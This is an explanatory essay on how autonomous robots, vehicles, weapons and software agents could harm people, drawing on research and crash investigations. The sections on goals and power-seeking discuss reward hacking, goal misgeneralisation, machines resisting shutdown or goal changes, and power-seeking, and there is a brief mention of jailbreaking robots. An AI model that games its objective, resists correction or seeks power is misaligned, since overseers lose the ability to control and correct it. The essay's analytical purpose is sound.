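# How advanced autonomous machines could harm humans, and whether the harm could be existential

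## What counts as an autonomous machine, and what counts as existential harm

An autonomous machine is a robot, vehicle, weapon or software agent that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts towards a goal without a person approving each step. People already use such machines to look after the elderly, carry passengers, guard buildings and shoot down missiles. Engineers, philosophers and governments have asked how these machines could injure people when nobody intended it. Some have also asked whether the harm could be existential, meaning that it would end humanity or take away humanity's control over its future.

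*How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) traces the worry about machine takeover to the novelist Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines might one day hold supremacy over the world, and to the mathematician Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that people should expect intelligent machines to take control eventually. Film-makers took up the idea long before most academics did. Vold and Harris think the films have misled people by dwelling on conscious machines that choose to destroy humanity. The scholarly arguments require only a capable machine whose goal takes no account of people, and the machine need not be conscious or hate anyone.

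### The loop of sensing, deciding and acting

A driverless taxi runs this loop many times a second. Cameras and other sensors measure the road, software estimates where the other cars and the pedestrians are and picks a path, and the motor, steering and brakes carry out the choice. By then the scene has changed, so the sensors measure it again. A fault at any stage can cause harm. The taxi may fail to detect a cyclist, which is a fault of perception. It may also detect the cyclist and still pass too close because its software gives too much weight to a quick journey. Better cameras would not fix this second fault, which lies in the taxi's objective, meaning the score, rule or instruction that its designers set it to satisfy.

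Even a thermostat senses, decides and acts by this description, which is one reason to treat autonomy as a matter of degree. The standards body ISO (2021) defines autonomy as the ability to carry out intended tasks, based on sensing and the machine's current state, without human intervention. It also defines a robot as a programmed and powered mechanism with some degree of autonomy. In a draft, ISO adds that the autonomy of a particular application can be graded by the quality of its decisions and by its independence.

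Many industrial robots have little of either and repeat movements that an engineer has programmed. Newer robots increasingly run on vision-language-action models, which are large neural networks that take in camera images and a written instruction and predict the next small movement, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Nobody writes a rule for each situation, so the designers have to infer from tests how the robot will behave in a new one. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) noted in *Embodied AI*, a survey of AI systems with physical bodies, that such systems had completed half-marathons and unpacked groceries with little prior context, although the hardware lagged behind the models.

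Software agents also count as autonomous machines. They run the same loop inside computers, reading files, messages or web pages, deciding on a step, and sending a command. A badly chosen objective is a problem for a program just as it is for a robot. Perlo and colleagues point out that a purely virtual system, unlike a robot, cannot hit or cut anyone directly, but software can reach physical things through equipment that other people own. They also warn that AI-generated cyberattacks could target robots.

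According to Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, AI in the war in Iran already automates or advises on steps before and after anyone aims a weapon. On this view, autonomy may come to lie more in a network of connected systems than in any single drone. Official definitions can miss this. For example, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which sets American policy on such weapons, excludes cyberspace capabilities.

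### Service, defence and pursuit

A machine's purpose affects how it can harm people. Driverless taxis and care robots in homes for the elderly are both built for service. A care robot works within arm's reach of frail people, and any injury it causes is a failure to do what it was built for.

A missile-defence system on a warship detects an incoming missile, works out where to intercept it and fires, and it may have to do so faster than a crew could discuss the decision. A Department of Defense directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. To allow for the speed needed in defence, the directive waives that extra review for supervised systems that protect a manned base or vessel against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they select only equipment as targets, not people.

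The standard example of a machine that pursues its target is the loitering munition, a flying bomb that waits over an area until it finds something to attack. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, detects and destroys enemy radar transmitters. According to Just Security, it arguably met the Pentagon's technical definition of an autonomous weapon even then. A loitering munition is meant to use force, and the failure to fear is that it attacks the wrong target. Guard robots that patrol public spaces are a civilian example of pursuit, at least where their operators set them to follow intruders.

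### How much a person decides

The usual terms for human involvement come from the military and are based on the person's role, not the machine's sophistication. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the United States Congress, describes three categories. With a human *in the loop*, the weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon selects and attacks targets itself while an operator watches and can halt it. With the human *out of the loop*, the weapon selects and attacks targets without further intervention after someone switches it on.

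The terms also apply to civilian machines. A care robot that must get a nurse's approval before each lift has a human in the loop. If it lifts patients by itself while the nurse watches with a stop button, the nurse is on the loop. If it lifts them with nobody watching, humans are out of the loop.

These labels can suggest more human control than there is. Under the Pentagon's directive, a supervised weapon is still autonomous because it does not wait for permission, so the operator has to notice a mistake and interrupt the weapon before the damage becomes unacceptable. Even with a human in the loop, a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, rank them and time the shot, as long as the operator chooses the target. A "fire and forget" missile, for example, steers itself to a target that a person picked before launch.

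The same machine can also operate with different degrees of autonomy. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. Yet an operator still makes the final decision on whether to attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive that Just Security cites. The drone's autonomy therefore depends partly on orders, which can change faster than hardware.

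American policy requires that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each attack. According to a separate Congressional Research Service note (2026), a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate autonomously. All these definitions date from the directive's January 2023 text, which the White House in 2026 told the Pentagon to review and update within 90 days.

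### From injury to global catastrophe

The harm that any of these machines might do falls into one of four levels. The lowest is injury, including the death of one person or a few. Perlo and colleagues cite several reports that industrial injuries rose after AI-controlled robots were introduced, so harm at this level is already documented. The next level is mass casualties, which a missile-defence battery could cause with one decision if it mistook a full airliner for an attacker.

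The next level of harm is global catastrophe, for which the literature has no agreed threshold. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a peer-reviewed survey of the ways humanity might die out, records one proposal of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of deaths equal to a tenth of the world's population. With more than eight billion people alive, the second death toll is at least eighty times the first. A claim that a machine "could cause a global catastrophe" is therefore unclear unless the writer states the threshold.

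At the top stands existential catastrophe, and no number of deaths short of everyone settles whether an event belongs there.

### What makes a catastrophe existential

Much of the literature uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definitions. In his 2013 version, as ÓhÉigeartaigh reports it, an existential risk threatens either the "premature extinction" of the intelligent life that began on Earth or a drastic and permanent loss of its potential to develop in desirable ways. If either happens, it is an existential catastrophe.

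Bostrom's earlier formulation, in *Existential Risks*, referred simply to annihilation, without the word "premature". The word matters because, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will go extinct eventually, if only when the universe can no longer support life. An extinction that physics made unavoidable would not be a catastrophe in any sense that could guide a decision, but an early one would be.

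ÓhÉigeartaigh, who draws often on Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), counts three kinds of outcome under the definition: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers though some people live on, and a dystopia in which organised society continues but can never escape a terrible condition. Permanent disempowerment, where people survive but can never regain control over their collective future, fits most naturally under dystopia. Collapse and dystopia both leave survivors, so they are existential only if they are permanent. People living through a collapse could not know whether it was permanent, but if their descendants rebuilt civilisation after a thousand years, the collapse would not have been existential, however dreadful it was.

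The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 17.4 million and 100 million people, according to estimates collected by ÓhÉigeartaigh, or between 1 and 5 per cent of everyone alive at the time. That exceeds the lower threshold for a global catastrophe but not the higher one. Even so, the pandemic was not existential, because the survivors kept their farms, cities, schools and governments, and the world's population has since grown several times over. Bostrom puts a world war fought with conventional weapons in the same class of risks, which he calls "endurable", though he adds that endurable does not mean acceptable.

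Nuclear war is a harder case. One team of modellers, whose work ÓhÉigeartaigh reviews, estimates that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine after smoke dimmed the sun. Another team expects less smoke and milder effects. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks such a war would be unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would badly weaken the world's ability to cope with whatever came next. Vold and Harris distinguish catastrophes that cause extinction directly, by killing everyone, from those that cause it indirectly, by destroying what the survivors need to carry on. To cause extinction directly, a catastrophe would have to reach every community, and humans live in a very wide range of places.

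*Calamity Theory*, a book on the idea of existential risk, objects in its chapter *Endgame Philosophy* that Bostrom's ranking of disasters puts genocide and other historic mass violence in a less serious category because they destroyed only part of humanity. The objection has force, because epidemics that followed European colonists killed about 90 per cent of the indigenous population of the Americas, by an estimate ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, and many of those societies ended as a result. Bostrom does grant that a globally endurable disaster can be terminal for a persecuted group. His ranking is probably best used to measure how far harm spreads and whether anyone can undo it. Concluding that a massacre deserves less attention than a remote chance of extinction would take a further moral argument, which people who accept his definitions can still reject.

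Workplace injuries, air disasters and pandemics leave records, but an existential catastrophe, the top rung, has never happened. Vold and Harris conclude that arguments for one must be theoretical and that its likelihood is hard to estimate with the ordinary methods of risk analysis. A robot accident can confirm that a certain kind of fault occurs in practice, but it cannot by itself show that the fault would spread across the world or that people could never put it right.

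### Three pathways, and a separate cause

Three pathways could carry a machine from ordinary operation to harm that nobody intended:

- **Misspecified goals:** designers give the machine an objective that omits or misstates something they care about, and the machine satisfies it at people's expense.
- **Instrumental behaviour:** the machine gathers resources, or acts to stay switched on, because doing so helps with whatever other goal it has.
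- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably stop, correct or replace a machine or a system of machines.

These pathways can combine. A care robot with a slightly wrong objective is a nuisance, but it becomes a much more serious problem if the staff cannot switch it off. The argument for existential risk that Vold and Harris reconstruct depends on a system that people may be unable to control, that has goals that conflict with human values, and that tends to pursue sub-goals that work against human interests.

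Deliberate misuse by people is a separate cause of harm. Perlo and colleagues describe research in which robots that run on language models were vulnerable to "jailbreaking", the use of crafted inputs to get round a model's safety limits. An attacker could use this method to deliberately make a robot run into people. The harmful goal belongs to the attacker, and a perfectly obedient machine would be no safer. ÓhÉigeartaigh lists three routes from AI to global catastrophe. Two depend largely on what people do with the technology, either waging more destructive wars or using it to develop other dangerous technologies faster than anyone can govern them. Only the third, loss of control over a highly capable system, begins with the machine. Deliberate use and loss of control may also occur in the same case, for example if a government chose to launch autonomous weapons and then found that it could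 not recall them.

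## How machines built to serve can harm people through badly specified goals

A family that buys a household robot wants a clean home in which nobody gets hurt. The designers cannot program that wish directly, so they write an objective, such as a score for how many things are in their proper places, and train the robot until it scores well. Training produces a behaviour, a tendency to do certain things in certain situations, which leads to acts in the family's home, such as lifting a vase. Each step can go wrong. The score may ignore the safety of a toddler standing under the vase. Training may instil a habit that earned high scores in the test homes only by coincidence. A robot with a sound objective and good habits can still hurt a sleeping cat that it mistakes for a cushion.

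Researchers use separate names for failures that involve goals. A score that leaves out the toddler is a *misspecified goal*. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the objective in a way the designers did not intend, as when a tidying robot sweeps everything into a cupboard, where its camera detects no clutter. It overlaps with misspecification because it usually exploits a gap in the objective. *Goal misgeneralisation* can happen even when the objective is right, so closing such gaps does not rule it out. If the toys belonged in a red box in every training home, the robot may have learned to put toys into red things. In a home with a red wood stove, it would then put them in the stove.

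### What a missing term costs

Suppose the robot has 10 units of effort to divide between tidiness, *t*, and care, *c*, such as slowing down near people and checking before it lifts. The value to the family is ln *t* + ln *c*, but the designers' objective includes only *t*. The natural logarithm, ln, rises steeply at first and then flattens, so each added unit of tidiness or care is worth less than the one before. As either approaches zero, the value to the family falls without limit.

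| Tidiness *t* (what the objective counts) | Care *c* | True value to the family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

If the robot starts with one unit on tidiness, pursuing the objective benefits the family until *t* reaches 5. An engineer who stopped testing there would see the score and the family's satisfaction rise together and might conclude that the objective was fine. Beyond 5, the family loses more from reduced care than it gains from added tidiness, and at 9 it is only as well off as it was at the start. Between 9.9 and 9.99, tidiness improves by less than 1 per cent while the true value drops by 2.29. The robot has not malfunctioned, and a more capable one would reach the bottom of the table sooner.

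In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modeled a robot whose objective mentions only some of the features of the world that a person values. The person always prefers more of every feature, but resources are limited, and each feature has a floor below which it cannot go. The robot keeps raising its score until it reaches or approaches the highest score possible. They proved that if the world then settles into a final state, every feature missing from the objective ends up at its floor, because the robot could convert any amount above the floor into a higher score.

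That need not be a disaster, since some floors are tolerable. The main theorem gives two conditions under which it is one, for any chosen level of value to the person. First, the set of achievable states at least that good must be *compact*, which loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Second, the floor of at least one missing feature must be low enough. When both conditions hold, optimisation drives the person's value down to the chosen level, whichever algorithm the robot uses and whichever features the designers picked. Compactness is also necessary, because without it a robot could maximise some incomplete objective while the person's value kept returning to an acceptable level.

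The condition about floors matters in practice. If the family's value were ln *t* + ln(1 + *c*), neglecting care entirely would lower it only from 3.41, at the best split, to 2.30, at the robot's choice. The home would be worse, but not catastrophically so. An objective can therefore leave out plumped cushions without much harm, but not a child's safety.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell think systems that recommend posts and videos are the clearest existing example of the problem. Companies often rank items by measures of engagement, such as clicks, which are poor measures of truthfulness or time well spent. In a toy model with four valued features (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being), optimizing for any two of them makes total value rise for a while, level off and then fall.

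The theorem describes what eventually happens when a robot optimises one fixed objective without end. A domestic robot with a weak arm and a two-hour battery may never get far past *t* = 5. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several proposals for making systems safer by limiting how hard they optimise. These limits also make the systems less useful, since people generally buy capable machines for their capability. The theorem is therefore best taken as a warning about strong optimisers that people leave alone, and it gives no estimate of how soon trouble would start.

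### Remedies that work on paper

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that two changes to their model help. One is to forbid the robot from altering anything its objective does not mention. Suppose the household robot begins with one unit on tidiness, five on care and four idle. If it must leave care at five, it can only put the idle units into tidiness, so it stops at *t* = 5 with the family better off. Under this restriction, every increase in the robot's score also makes people better off. But the designers would have to make the robot avoid side effects on many things they have not listed, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that this will probably remain hard to do reliably.

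The other change is to let a person revise the objective at regular intervals. On its own, this guarantees nothing better than switching the robot off at once, for a gain of zero, because the robot could wreck something unmentioned for a trivial gain before the first check. The guarantee improves if the robot never wastes resources, lowering an unmentioned feature only when this raises the score. The person should then choose the features that currently matter most for the resources they use. In the tidiness example, an extra unit of effort is worth about 1/*t* on tidying and 1/*c* on care. A family starting from *t* = 1 would tell the robot to tidy and stop it when *t* reaches 5, where the two values are equal.

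This works only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how fast people check on it. The robot must also not interfere with the revision, so shutdown resistance, discussed later, would undo the remedy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the process converges on the best achievable outcome when both changes are in force, under some further assumptions about the shape of the person's preferences. Combining the two changes also means facing the practical difficulties of both.

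Designers can misspecify a goal by adding a term as well as by omitting one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses objectives that give a small reward for something useful only as a means to the real goal. In its main example, reaching the real goal gives a large reward, M, but then commits the agent to a very long time in an ordinary state. Waiting at the intermediate state gives an average of M/20 per step. If the round trip to the real goal takes much more than 20 steps, waiting yields more reward per step, so the agent never goes. Similarly, a care robot with a small bonus for a full battery could stay on its charger while a patient lay on the floor. The designers' mistake would look minor, because a charged battery is useful to a care robot.

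### When the objective is right and the learned goal is wrong

All of this assumes that the robot pursues the objective its designers wrote, which machine learning does not guarantee. Training rewards behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour in every situation the training covered.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave what they describe as the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. They trained agents on simple video games using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. In CoinRun, an agent dodges enemies and obstacles and is rewarded only for touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved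 it elsewhere, the agent still dodged the hazards skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The agents may still have been somewhat drawn to the coin, because they missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

Agents in other games also learned substitutes for the intended goal. Agents that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. Agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. Another game rewarded agents for opening chests. Its training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the levels had twice as many keys as chests, the agents still collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys earned nothing.

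An observer has to decide whether such an agent has a goal or is merely malfunctioning. Langosco and colleagues compare how well the recorded behaviour is explained by an agent optimising some reward function and by a "device", meaning a mechanism with no goal. They call the failure goal misgeneralisation when the agent earns little of the intended reward and the goal-directed explanation fits its behaviour better. By this test, a robot that freezes in an unfamiliar kitchen has only lost its competence, while one that efficiently loads toys into the stove has misgeneralised. The second robot can do more damage because its skills still work.

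More varied training helps. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level then found them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, claims to fix the problem by letting the agent keep learning in the changed levels without any information about reward there. A household robot trained this way would need some safe experience of the new kitchen before its mistakes could do harm.

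These experiments used small networks and arcade games, so they show that the failure is possible, but not how often it would occur in a home robot. Varying the training conditions also helps only if designers know what to vary. The researchers knew the coin's position was misleading because they had arranged it, but the designers of a care robot may not notice that every patient in their training data wore pale pyjamas.

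### Two driverless cars

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at a place with no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the car's software did in the last seconds. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, early enough to stop. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a vehicle again, and later as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane. It never predicted that she would walk in front of the car.

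According to the NTSB, the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software did not assign a likely destination to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted the woman's crossing from her measured movement, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, and it never did. The designers' assumption about where people walk and the perception fault therefore made each other worse.

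The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, and what it did next has more to do with goals. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and needlessly, so they had programmed it to delay braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. When the second ended, the hardest braking the design permitted still could not prevent a collision. In such cases the design called for an alarm and a gentle slowdown, and it ruled out using the maximum permitted braking just to make a crash less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

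A rule to brake hard only when that will prevent the collision gives no weight to making the impact slower. This resembles the missing term in the tidiness example, except that people wrote the rule and it wasn't learned in training. Uber later changed the software to brake even when that would only slow the impact, and to keep an object's history when its classification changed. The company had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In simulations that Volvo ran with ideal sensors, its system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 versions of her path and cut the speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

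The operator, who was the last safeguard, had a television programme streaming on her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also faulted Uber for removing a second operator from its cars and for rarely checking on the one who remained. It listed Arizona's weak oversight and the pedestrian's impairment among the contributing factors. A badly specified goal was one cause of the death, and perhaps not the main one.

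On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian with a Nissan and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, following a rule meant to improve safety, it set off again to pull over to the side of the road, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

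*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two investigations commissioned by Cruise, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The taxi was pulling over to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition", which means only a stable stopped condition intended to reduce the risk of a crash. Getting out of traffic is sensible after many collisions, but here the software had recorded a side impact when the woman had in fact gone under the front of the car. A mapping error also contributed. According to Cruise, the software failed to recognise that the taxi was already in the outermost lane. The pull-over ended early only because the wheels slipped against her body and the software detected abnormal motion. It might otherwise have continued for as much as 100 feet.

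Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, but the design was inadequate for a person under the car. Cruise's recall notice, quoted by NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, described a defect that could make the car try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary". The engineers had used "pull over after a collision" as a substitute for "do no further harm", and had not provided for a situation in which pulling over would cause more harm. The case resembles CoinRun, but the engineers chose this substitute themselves, so misspecification is the better name. Perception also failed. If the taxi had recorded a frontal collision with a person, it would have made an emergency stop.

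Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably struck" the woman in the first impact, but Koopman disputes this. He cites Exponent's own calculation that the taxi would have avoided her if it had braked as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before contact. He also notes that the taxi had more than doubled its speed earlier, while she was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone in time. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Koopman has the stronger case that the collision was avoidable in principle, though a car that braked whenever it made such a prediction would stop often and might cause other crashes.

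The case also tests whether regular human correction works as a remedy. Remote staff connected to the taxi within about five seconds of impact, but it had already begun pulling over before they could act. Correction by regulators also went badly, since they can only order repairs for failures they know about. Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. Cruise played or tried to play the officials a video, sometimes over a poor connection, and did not point out the dragging. The lawyers did not find that the company had set out to deceive anyone.

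### Ordinary robot accidents

Most people killed by robots at work died in much simpler circumstances. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched federal records of workplace deaths for words such as "robot" and "driverless" and confirmed 41 cases. In 78 per cent, the robot struck the worker while moving under its own power. Stationary robots, mostly the kind factories install behind a barrier, accounted for 83 per cent of the deaths. At least 24 of the 41 workers died during maintenance, often while clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. In a typical case that federal investigators examined in 1984, a worker walked into a die-casting robot's enclosure without cutting the power, and the arm hit him.

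South Korea's records give a larger sample, mostly of injuries. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) covers 369 accidents from 2009 to 2019. Robots trapped or crushed workers in 52 per cent of them and collided with workers in 36 per cent. Lee and colleagues classed unsafe behaviour, such as reaching into a dangerous place, as the direct cause of 237 accidents. That label can be unfair to the worker, because someone who clears a jam without stopping the line may be following the factory's usual practice. Lee and colleagues argue that employers should look beyond the direct cause to organisation, training and psychology.

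Neither study recorded whether the robot's objective was at fault, so its share can only be estimated. In a loose sense, most of the American deaths involved an incomplete objective, because the robot's program continued as if nobody were there. But the engineers relied on cages and power locks to keep people away from moving arms, and the accidents happened when someone got past these protections or nobody used them. If a wrong goal means that a machine chose a harmful act because it served a faulty objective, the share of the 41 deaths is probably close to zero. One such case would be 2.4 per cent. In the Korean series, 132 accidents, or 36 per cent, were not blamed on unsafe behaviour. That is a generous upper limit for the share caused by wrong goals, since the 132 would also include accidents caused by missing guards and other unsafe conditions.

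These figures offer little reassurance because they describe machines that repeat a fixed movement and so have hardly any room to pursue a bad goal. The deaths stayed roughly level from one five-year period to the next, although annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose about eightfold between 1993 and 2017. Fences and power locks partly explain this, but they do not transfer to a home. A humanoid robot that helps someone out of bed cannot work behind a fence, so much of the protection has to come from how it behaves. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lagged behind the technology. Most of the research covered physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls, and less of it covered security or standards.

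### What a better grasp of instructions would fix

A robot that runs on a language model has an advantage over one guided only by a tidiness score, because it can fill in conditions that its designers never wrote. Its training text includes many people explaining what they mean, so it may infer that "clear the table" does not include taking away the baby's medicine or moving the arm of someone sitting there. This is real progress on misspecified goals, and it makes the old picture of a robot that follows a careless order to the letter less plausible.

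In terms of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, a robot that understands more of what people want has more features in its objective. The danger remains as long as one important feature is missing and neglecting it could cause severe harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a complete specification impractical and perhaps impossible. A robot can avoid some of this danger by asking the family before it does something unusual, because they can then supply the missing feature. This works only if the robot can recognize that the act is unusual.

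A machine may understand an instruction and still not follow it. A robot might correctly describe where the toys belong but carry them to the stove, if training rewarded it for moving toys into red things and never tested it with red things where toys don't belong. Engineers would have to check what it does in varied conditions as well as what it says. A machine can also cause harm because it fails to recognize what is in front of it. Even the clearest order to protect pedestrians would not have helped in Tempe, because the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian.

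A goal can also be badly specified because it doesn't specify whose instructions count. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model one person with consistent preferences and leave groups of people and the limits of human rationality to later work. A care robot may get conflicting orders from a patient who wants to walk unaided and a nurse who fears a fall. It could understand both orders perfectly and still have no objective that determines which to follow.

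## Why machines with different goals might all seek power or resist being stopped

A nurse can limit the damage from a care robot's faulty objective as long as the off switch works, but the robot might try to disable the switch even if no one programmed it to. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that sufficiently advanced machines would tend to protect themselves unless someone took steps to prevent it, because staying switched on is useful for almost any task. Bostrom developed the argument in 2012.

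### The argument from instrumental convergence

The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the argument with a robot that fetches coffee. His summary, repeated in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), is that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. The robot has no fear of death and its only objective is to deliver coffee, but it will fail if someone switches it off on the way. A robot that always picks the plan most likely to deliver coffee will therefore favour plans in which nobody can switch it off.

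Bostrom's best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would avoid shutdown for the same reason as the coffee robot. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) explains that it would also try to stop anyone from changing its goal, because a machine that switched to minimising paperclips would probably leave fewer of them. Money, energy, computing power and information would all help it, and with enough of them it might turn all the matter in the solar system into paperclips. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a similar outcome from a machine with a purely intellectual task. To prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, it might convert the planet and everyone on it into computer hardware.

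Philosophers call a goal *final* if an agent pursues it for its own sake and *instrumental* if it helps achieve another goal. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that certain instrumental goals would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The usual list includes survival, resources, information and better reasoning. Tarsney points out that most of these are forms of power, meaning the ability to influence what happens.

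A companion to this argument is the orthogonality thesis, which Vold and Harris state as the claim that a system's intelligence is logically independent of its goals. If that is right, a machine clever enough to take over a factory could still care only about paperclips. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it gives no reason to expect that anyone will build such a machine.

Bostrom's thesis also mixes a claim about what would be useful to machines with a claim about what they will do. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates the two in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. A machine might likewise have a use for power but not seek it. It might also seek only a little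 power, as people do when they work for a salary without wanting to rule the world. The argument supports a fear of existential catastrophe only if many kinds of machine would probably seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. That is a far stronger claim than Bostrom's claim about usefulness, and several researchers have looked for mathematics that would support it.

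### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Suppose a machine can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. An observer who knows nothing about its goals might treat the value it gives to each of the four outcomes as an independent draw from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the one the machine values most, so staying on is best for it with probability 3/4. If staying on let it choose among 99 outcomes, the probability would be 99/100.

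*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses Markov decision processes, which are models in which a machine moves between states and collects a reward that depends on the state it is in. Shutdown is a terminal state, which the machine can never leave. The paper's main result does not depend on a particular distribution of rewards. If there are four possible outcomes, including shutdown, then four different rewards, such as 10, 4, 2 and 1, can be assigned to them in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of these assignments, and another outcome gets it in the other 18. In the paper, "most" reward functions favour an action if, for every possible set of rewards, at least as many assignments favour it as favour the alternative. The paper proves that if a machine maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, most reward functions favour ending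 up somewhere other than any given terminal state.

In the video game Pac-Man, for example, the game stops for good if a ghost catches the player, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other lasting situations. Most reward functions therefore make it best to avoid dying immediately, even though most of them are very different from the game's normal score.

Turner and colleagues also define a machine's power in a given state as, roughly, how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, a machine stuck in one state has a power of 1/2. A machine that can settle in whichever of two states has the higher reward has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the higher of two draws.

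More power is not always the better choice, even for a perfect planner. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an environment in which one move leads to a state with a power of 0.75 and another to a state with a power of 0.67. The first move is best for only a third of the randomly drawn reward functions, because it is a detour for the rest. Similarly, a delivery robot could reach more addresses after driving to a depot for a larger battery, but the trip would waste time if most of its parcels were for the street it was already in.

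The main theorem makes strong assumptions. The machine must behave optimally, which trained machines rarely do in complicated settings, and know exactly which state it is in. The number of states must also be finite. Turner and colleagues expect their conclusions to hold more widely but have not proved this. They also conjecture that such machines would gather resources at other agents' expense. They concede that designers try to choose good rewards rather than picking them at random, but think it may be hard to find rewards that give no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

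### From random goals to trained machines

Thorstad's main objection to the theorem is that counting possible goals is little help in predicting which goals a machine will have. For example, he values helping an old woman across the road more than robbing her. If blackmail and murder were added as options, most ways of shuffling his values among the options would favour a crime. He would still be no more likely to commit one, because his values came from his upbringing rather than from shuffling.

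He also describes how designers could exploit the theorem by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the machine can move around in but never leave, and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, most reward functions favour going there, which would give designers an easy way to make machines harmless. A defender of the theorem could reply that any sensible machine would value the states in Dreamland alike because they are so similar. If so, the number of states was never a good guide to what the machine would do.

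This is a good objection to counting states, but it does not affect Russell's example of the coffee robot. The robot would avoid both Dreamland and shutdown because no coffee would arrive in either case. Because the example depends on the robot's goal, it covers only machines with goals of that sort.

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried in 2023 to account for training in the mathematics. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out their argument. They assume that a machine is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have produced the best behaviour in the situations it met during training. In a new situation where every option leads to states the machine has never visited, training does not constrain how it values those states, so the counting argument applies again. For each reward function that favours shutdown, swapping two rewards gives an equally likely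 one that does not, provided that the machine cares enough about the distant future. If the machine could settle in many other states, shutdown becomes very unlikely.

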